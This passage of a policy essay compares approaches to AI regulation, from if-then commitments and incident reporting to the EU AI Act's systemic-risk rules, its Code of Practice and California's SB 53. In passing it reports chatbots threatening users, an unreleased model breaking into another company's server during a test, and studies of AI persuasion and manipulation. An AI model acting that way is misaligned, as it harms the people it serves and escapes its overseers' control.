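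The signatories concede that better security could have prevented some of those incidents, which they call "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. If he is right, the case for a treaty against catastrophe is weaker, but there is still good reason to adopt containment standards, since better engineering would solve most of the problem. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, objected for a different reason. She thinks the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

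### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust both forecasts of catastrophe and the drastic measures based on them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover its patient records after an attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

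Better security helps a hospital even if AI progress stalls, and the hospital needs it more if progress accelerates. Licensing could limit powerful AI to a few approved companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor worry would concentrate power and make society more vulnerable to one company's failure.

AI companies and their business customers have made a similar case for cybersecurity. In a 2026 open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they warned that there is only a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated attacks. According to DW, the signatories want governments to pay for defending essential services that lack staff or money. This is useful advice, but taxpayers would cover part of a cost that the signatories' own products may increase.

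The letter's warning also shows the main weakness of relying on resilience. If dangerous attacks will spread within months, hospitals don't have decades to adapt. Recovery is much harder after a pandemic than after a computer failure. Vaccines and better ventilation would reduce the damage, but they couldn't undo deaths that had already happened. Resilience is therefore a good first policy under almost any forecast, but it can't replace controls on irreversible harms.

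### Opposition to new rules

The American administration's main argument in 2026 is that regulation could make the country lose its lead over China. In September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He acknowledged that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, and blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that "won't happen".

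Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, accepted that rogue AI is a risk but thought "the far bigger risk" was a hostile actor with better AI than America has for its defence, according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*. Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated America's AI lead at six to nine months.

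If the lead is that short, a one-year pause in the United States alone could give the lead to a country that takes fewer precautions, without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to incident reports, which need not delay a model, though they take some staff time. Bengio replies that the race is a choice and threatens every country, so he wants international agreements. These would answer the objection only if each country could check that the others were complying.

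Opponents of regulation also rely on uncertain estimates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions. A legislator who wants strong evidence of a risk before voting for a law should demand equally strong evidence of the law's cost.

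The administration is divided, and some officials want stronger safety measures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in September it signed a voluntary accord with leading developers. In October the administration lifted its block on American companies giving AISI early access to their models, as CNA reported. This early access will produce evidence without a new law.

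Congress may soon go further. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

### Present harms

Other critics think that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people whom AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. A government can help someone who has lost a job or a welfare payment because of faulty software without forecasting future risks. Parliamentary time is limited, and the best-known scientific report on AI risk dropped discrimination and privacy to concentrate on emerging dangers.

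American state legislatures provide a partial test of whether one concern displaces the other. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that in 2026 they were considering rules on chatbots for children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of AI catastrophes at the same time. They had retreated from broader laws, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, but this was because governors considered those laws too burdensome for the industry.

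In these states, concern about costs seems to have done more than fear of catastrophe to stop the rules on bias. The two subjects may still compete, since nobody knows what legislators would have passed if catastrophe had not been on the agenda. Research budgets and specialist staff time may be better places to look for crowding out, because a government can't easily use the same money or hours for both.

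### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is biased by the people who hold it. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the academics who study AI.

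Some gaps in the evidence exist because harms are subtle or rare, not because of anyone's interests. Researchers can easily notice when a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtle differences in how it describes that group are harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead people about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. A government that acts only on harms it has already measured will tend to neglect both kinds of danger.

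Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a doctor's testimony about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990 and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show that the critics of SB 1047 were wrong. There was also far better evidence in 1965 that smoking kills than in 2024 that AI would cause a catastrophe.

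They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, including a vice president at Meta, had business interests that the paper did not list. The paper later acknowledged that several of its authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers ought to know this, though it doesn't refute the paper's arguments.

The most useful part of their argument is a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Uncertainty about an ingredient can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence. They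 have 15 proposals, which fall roughly into these kinds:

- public institutes that study risks and test AI systems
- registration of the most capable models, with details of their intended uses and the computing power behind them
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent organisation, and a plan to reduce the risks
- reports on how people use a model after release, and on serious incidents
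- written descriptions of security measures and of how to shut a model down
- access to these documents for regulators, with an edited version for the public
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors
- labels on content that AI has produced

Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in a lawsuit. The proposal about courts addresses this problem. If the law required companies to document dangers and courts could compare their records, a developer with unusually thin records would look careless.

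Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the EU in February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 proposals, while the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. Some have since passed new laws, so the counts are out of date.

Casper and colleagues consider the disadvantage of requiring companies to register their models "practically negligible". That is plausible for a company that spends billions on AI, but independent assessments and constant monitoring cost more than filling in a form, and Casper and colleagues don't estimate the total. Detailed incident reports could also help attackers, and companies may write long documents that contain very little useful information for a regulator. A government would need enough specialists to read them.

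Bommasani and colleagues disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the dispute suggests, since their 2024 paper also supports transparency and reports of misuse. Casper and colleagues would require developers to provide the information now, while Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study of what developers should disclose and to whom. The 2025 *Science* article moved towards requiring disclosure. Casper and Bommasani both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*.

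Process rules, such as requiring developers to register their models, can't prevent irreversible harm on their own. If a developer registers a dangerous model and publishes it the next day, the government will know more about the model but will not have prevented its release. The government also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the information it receives is alarming.

### If-then commitments

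An if-then commitment specifies in advance which finding will trigger which action. For example, if independent testers find that a model doubles beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task, the developer must not release the model until its safeguards pass an agreed test. People who disagree about when a model will do this, or whether one ever will, can still agree on the response. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a national "blueprint" of this kind that would match possible capabilities and harms with policy responses.

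Evidence of a risk has to come early enough for action to help. A rule that applies only after an attack has killed people is too late for an engineered virus, but it may be the only kind that politicians will accept. Greg Jensen, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, warned that it may take AI "killing people" before anyone tries to restrain it.

The commitment should also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, as the Active Site trial was. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two approaches. In some systems, new evidence of danger triggers protective measures, while in others the developer must provide evidence of safety before release. After an inconclusive test, the developer could release the model under the first approach but not under the second.

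Developers have adopted many such commitments voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. At Anthropic, one commitment did not work, but another led the company to add extra protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without waiting for proof of the danger.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

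Anthropic's reasoning resembles Hassett's argument about China. If one developer pauses and the others don't, it loses customers and influence, and the dangerous technology may arrive almost as soon. The problem is real, but a promise that a company will keep only while it is ahead is of little use to a government. Measuring danger differently would not have solved this, because a pause was too expensive for one company to take alone and nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep its word. Extra safeguards on a model cost much less than a pause, which probably explains why Anthropic kept its first commitment.

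A law could solve both problems by applying the same trigger to every competing developer and giving a regulator the power to enforce it. Amodei similarly wrote in September 2026 that the best way to slow development was "via regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", as quoted by The Straits Times. A US law would still leave out Chinese developers unless the two governments agreed on common triggers. Legislators can also abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive, though they have to vote publicly to do so.

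Independent testing is especially important here because a developer that must delay its product if it finds a dangerous ability has a good reason not to look for one.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help to answer.

| Question | Why the answer matters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a clear warning before serious harm? | Waiting is safer if there will | Records of near misses, and how much capabilities change between releases |
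| Can society recover from the harm? | Resilience may be enough if it can | Recovery times after cyberattacks and disease outbreaks |
| How much does a rule delay developers? | A long delay could reduce a country's lead | Costs and release dates before and after existing laws took effect |
| Will companies disclose problems voluntarily? | If they will, fewer reporting duties are needed | Comparisons of company disclosures with independent investigations |
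| Does work on catastrophe displace work on present harms? | Governments may need separate budgets for each | Spending, staff and hearing time for each subject |

Incident reporting would help answer several of these questions, and it has unusually broad support. Bommasani and colleagues, Casper and colleagues, Bengio, and the signatories of the October letter all want some form of it. Even people who think AI catastrophes are very unlikely could accept it, because a registry with few serious incidents would support their view.

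The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the risk of a mistake while the facts are unknown. Bengio puts that risk on developers, who would have to prove that their systems are safe. In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues put more of it on the public, since supporters of a restrictive law would have to prove the danger first. Existing laws take both approaches. A company can't sell a new medicine without evidence that it is safe, but it can usually sell office software without prior approval.

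A legislature can set different standards of evidence for different AI risks. It could require developers to provide evidence of safety where a mistake would be irreversible, as with the release of a downloadable model that might help people make biological weapons. For harms it can correct, such as those from faulty hiring programs, it could start with reporting requirements and wait for better evidence before imposing bans.

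## How the European Union turned assessed risks into duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes two main sets of duties on companies. One applies to particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, whatever technology they rely on. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, however people use them. Legislators wrote the list of uses and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change it. For general-purpose models, they defined systemic risk, set a few broad duties and left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

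### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A company that sells an AI system for one of these uses must identify the foreseeable risks, test the system and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A system is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. Most breaches carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

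Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use that belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. A danger in an entirely new area needs new legislation. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, which appear in the text published by the Council of the EU and fall roughly into six groups:

- the system itself: its purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes, and whether a person can override it
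- harm it has already caused, and how severe and widespread the harm could become
- the people affected: whether they can avoid the system, and whether they are in a weak position because of age, poverty or lack of knowledge
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the benefits of using the system
- existing law: whether other rules already prevent the harm or give people a remedy

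Suppose the Commission wanted Annex III to cover chatbots that tell people whether their symptoms need a doctor. The annex already includes systems that triage emergency patients, under essential services, so the Commission could argue that the chatbots belong to the same area. As evidence of harm, it could cite the physicians' grading of chatbot answers and the experiment by Bean and colleagues. It would not have to prove that a chatbot had injured anyone, because the criterion on past harm also covers "significant concerns", which documented allegations can support. Harm to health also never counts as easy to reverse. The arguments against adding the chatbots are that users can ignore the advice, some users have no doctor to ask, and medical device law may already cover a program sold for diagnosis.

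The Act gives the criteria no weights, so two officials could read the same studies and reach opposite conclusions. It also doesn't specify which of the listed uses a new one has to match in risk. If a new use only has to be as risky as the least risky one on the list, the Commission can add many more.

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and its removal must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission also needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to create a new exemption for systems on the list, wording that is absent from the rules for adding a use. The rules therefore make duties easier to keep than to remove when evidence is weak. The European Parliament and the governments in the Council have three months to object to any change, and can extend that by another three.

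Classifying AI systems by their intended use works best when a system has a known purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that books flights, writes software and answers email may not be intended for any of the high-risk uses the Act lists, although it could be used for several of them.

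### When a model poses systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

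Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses computing power as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

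6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

The model is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold. The count also includes later training and the production of artificial training data. If these added 5 × 10²⁴ operations to the original total, the model would cross the threshold without changing in size.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results, autonomy and the number of users. It presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered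 business users in the EU have access.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people attack it
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack

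Lawyers disagree about whether high capability alone is enough to put a model in this class. It is enough on a literal reading of Article 51, and the legislators' explanatory text supports this reading by describing systemic risks as the result of "particularly high capabilities". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that all three features of the definition have to be present, because otherwise a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk without posing one.

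The developer's right to claim an exception supports them, since it would have little purpose if capability settled the matter. In practice, though, the difference is mostly about the burden of proof. The developer of a model above the threshold has to meet the duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. This is closer to Bengio's position on that burden than to the one Bommasani and colleagues took in 2024.

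### Risks that older models share

The requirement that a risk be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The first requires the whole category of risk to be new, which excludes almost everything, because older models can also help with fraud or cyberattacks. The second requires only that the capability be present in advanced models, so almost everything qualifies, since those models all produce text. The third requires the level of risk to be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others. They think the third reading prevails, although they would prefer a broader one.

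This is a test of marginal risk with older models as the baseline. Suppose that 2% of attempts at some fraud succeed without AI, 20% with an older model and 21% with the newest. The newest model adds too little to make the risk systemic, even though fraudsters who use it succeed about ten times as often as those without AI.

Hacker and colleagues also note that when better models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced and could lose its classification, although people still use it in the same way. The fixed computing threshold reduces this problem, because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations stays above it. But the developer could still argue that the model's capabilities are now ordinary.

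They suggest defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and stating separately which developers have to deal with it. Legislators could still exempt small companies to save them money, but they would have to say so instead of implying that small models can't cause widespread harm. This seems a clear improvement, and it would keep the factual judgment separate from the policy choice, as the American committee recommended for chemicals in 1983.

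### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Its procedure begins with two ways of identifying risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

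1. **Include the specified risks.** Every developer must assess CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
2. **Search for others.** The developer compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples. To find them, the developer considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what its tools and users allow it to do.
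3. **Filter the list.** A risk counts as systemic only if it has the three features in the Act's definition. Six further characteristics strengthen the case: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, develops quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or has an asymmetric impact, as when a few people can harm a great many.
4. **Describe scenarios and analyse them.** For each risk that remains, the developer works out how harm could come about, collects outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range or a verbal rating.
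5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the result with levels of risk that it has defined in advance, mostly by what the model can do, and allows a margin for error.
6. **Reduce the risk and repeat.** If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a loop that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The developer reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

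The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets developers use methods simpler than the state of the art only if these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. Few AI testing methods can conclusively rule out anything, so developers will rarely be able to use this exception for a serious risk.

The fifth step is the weakest because the Code sets no numerical limit on risk. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet a failure rate set by the regulator, but each AI developer defines its own risk levels. Two developers could follow the procedure correctly and accept very different chances of the same disaster. The AI Office can question a developer's choice, but it has no common limit to compare it with. The lack of a common limit was probably unavoidable in 2025, because the evidence for any particular number would have been weak, but it means the Code standardises the assessment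 much more than the level of safety.

### From six listed risks to four

Legislators had asked for the Code to include a taxonomy of systemic risks. As a starting point, they gave the drafters recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory paragraph listing concerns identified by "international approaches". The drafters worked in four groups, one of which dealt with risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards while also leading the *International AI Safety Report*. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on the taxonomy in a separate section that listed six types of risk.

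| Risk in the first draft (November 2024) | Related concern in recital 110 | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Easier access to weapons | Kept | Specified risk |
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Kept | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Models that don't follow human intent | Kept | Specified risk |
| AI that automates AI research | Models that train other models | No longer separate | Part of loss of control |
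| Persuasion and manipulation | Disinformation that threatens democratic values | Kept as harmful manipulation | Specified risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Harmful bias and discrimination | Optional | Only through the open-ended search |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on its main list of risks, though its drafters warned that passages they had left unchanged could still be revised. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks that developers could consider. In the month that draft was published, Brando Benifei and several other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in protest. They argued that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy should not be voluntary, because the Act itself covered those risks.

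Hacker and colleagues describe the dispute as one between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for harms already affecting vulnerable groups. The broader approach would have made developers' costs harder to predict. Hacker and colleagues call the final Code a compromise because it includes fundamental rights in the open-ended search for risks but not among the four specified risks.

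The difference matters because developers must assess the specified risks whether or not those risks are specific to advanced capabilities. A developer has to assess harmful manipulation even if it believes that older models manipulate people just as well. But it can stop considering discrimination if it concludes that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because older models are also biased. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers and the AI Office will give risks like discrimination much attention in practice.

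A reasonable argument for the shorter list is that a biased model usually harms people through a particular product, such as a hiring program or a credit check, and Annex III already covers many of those products. Evidence for this division is harder to find. Recital 110 lists discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks without ranking them, and the Code's appendix defines the four risks without citing studies that compare them with the risks left out. The final choice therefore reflects international practice and negotiation more than any published ranking.

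The drafters had somewhat more evidence about which measures experts favoured. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published in 2024 while they were working, surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Three stood out: sharing information about safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The Code contains a version of each, although a developer can sometimes avoid outside evaluation, for instance if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The survey measured what experts expected to work, since hardly anyone had tested these measures on AI developers.

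The drafts also became shorter and less prescriptive. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and dropped numerical performance indicators. The final version has ten such commitments.

### Harmful manipulation: from experiment to duty

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Experiments had already shown that chatbots can persuade people. In a study published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. The 95% confidence interval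 was wide, from 26% to 161%.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's opinions. It doesn't show that the change lasted, or that a chatbot could change an election, where voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. Later in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. They found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

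A developer following the Code must turn such results into a scenario. Suppose a campaign uses a model to contact two million voters privately. One in ten has a real conversation with it, and 3% of those switch from the main rival to the campaign's candidate.

2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 6,000 voters

Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so this would overturn a lead of just under 12,000. Equally persuasive human volunteers who could contact only 50,000 people would switch 150 votes. These figures are invented, but they show why a test of persuasiveness alone could mislead, since all of the model's added risk in this example comes from the number of conversations it can hold.

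The developer could therefore define its first level as a model that persuades as well as a trained volunteer, and its second as one that can also run thousands of conversations without supervision. To find out whether its model has reached either level, it would need an experiment with a control group and a test of how well the model runs a campaign by itself. If the model reached the second level, the developer might limit bulk accounts, block targeting based on health or religion, and watch for coordinated political messages after release. The Code doesn't require these levels or safeguards, but a signatory has to choose some and explain them to the AI Office.

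Under the specified list, a company that signs the chapter has to assess manipulation, whatever its earlier framework covered. This made a practical difference because developers did not agree that manipulation belonged in their safety frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, preferring to deal with it through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document from METR, includes manipulation alongside the other three specified risks.

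The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's decisions in a way that causes significant harm. Authorities can enforce that ban against a campaign that deceives voters, but mostly after the deception has happened. The model's developer has to consider the danger of such deception before release.

### Alerts, fines and signatories

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and the Commission has missed it. The alert must give reasons and facts. The Commission can then designate the model as posing systemic risk, demand documents or evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to. The panel can therefore only make a danger harder to ignore, which is still useful when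 a small developer builds an unexpectedly capable model below the computing threshold.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. No fine appears to have become public by early October 2026, but after only two months that is weak evidence about either developers' compliance or the Commission's willingness to act.

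The events of 2026 suggest that an early dispute could be over whether the Act's duties apply before a model is released. If an unreleased model breaks into another company's server during a test, its developer could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Until the Commission or a court decides, it will be unclear how far the duties extend to the period before release, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

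Some observers doubt that the Commission will enforce the rules against the largest developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers such enforcement politically fragile. It also cites a more hopeful argument that developers will apply the Code's safety measures worldwide because adapting a model to each market costs too much.

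By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, but the AI Office then has to judge methods that the company designed for itself.

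### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Legislators did not claim that the risks had turned out to be smaller, but explained that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected.

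The delay weakens the argument for leaving discrimination off the list of specified risks. If Annex III is the main protection against biased hiring programs, job applicants will lack that protection until its duties begin to apply in December 2027. Ordinary laws against discrimination still protect them, but an applicant who never learns why a program rejected her will find those laws hard to use.

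The Omnibus also narrows one of the ways a system becomes high-risk. An AI component inside a regulated product, such as a machine, now counts as a safety component only if the company intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature meant solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't count. This excludes some harmless software, but it relies heavily on the company's own description of its product's purpose.

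The Omnibus is stricter in another respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps.

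Hacker and colleagues also cite these apps as one example of how models far from the frontier can cause widespread harm. The rules on systemic risk would have missed many of the apps. The Commission could not have solved the problem by adding a use to Annex III, because the apps could then have stayed on the market under supervision. Legislators had to amend the list of prohibited practices, which they did about two years after adopting the Act, when the harm was already common.

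Finally, the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Legislators called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but left the number to later budgets.

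## Harm thresholds in American state laws and gaps in coverage elsewhere

In 2025 California passed the first American state law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. The law followed a failed bill and a report by experts. All three are public, so readers can trace which parts of the experts' advice became law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The failed bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

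Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large one would have faced strict standards even for trivial tasks. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science". The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that without it developers faced only unenforceable voluntary commitments (Office of Senator Wiener).

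Newsom then asked Chayes and two other scholars to lead a study, published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report did not endorse any bill. It argued that evidence for a law should include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. One of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had called for a "high evidentiary standard" the year before.

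Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that cite the experts' report and copy some of its wording, including the phrase "robust and transparent evidence environment". This is much clearer evidence of influence than anyone has found for the *International AI Safety Report*. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the experts' report.

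| Advice in the report | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More transparency from developers | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Where the training data came from, and the model's effects after release |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers explain how they use outside evaluators | A clear duty to use one, and legal protection for independent researchers |
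| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not punish staff who work on severe risks for reporting a danger | The new protection for other employees, who have to rely on general law |
| Reports of harmful incidents | Developers tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Near misses, and public access to the individual reports |
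| Thresholds that can change | A state department reviews each year which models and developers the law should cover | A similar review of the harm threshold |

The experts described their approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53 is weaker on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

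The law also kept a size test, the feature Newsom had criticised most. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators acknowledged that smaller models could become dangerous and might need another law. The size test burdens developers of harmless models less than it might have under SB 1047, because they mostly have to publish documents.

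### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. People sometimes shorten the first test to "50 deaths", but a gas attack that kills nobody and seriously injures 51 people would also meet it. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

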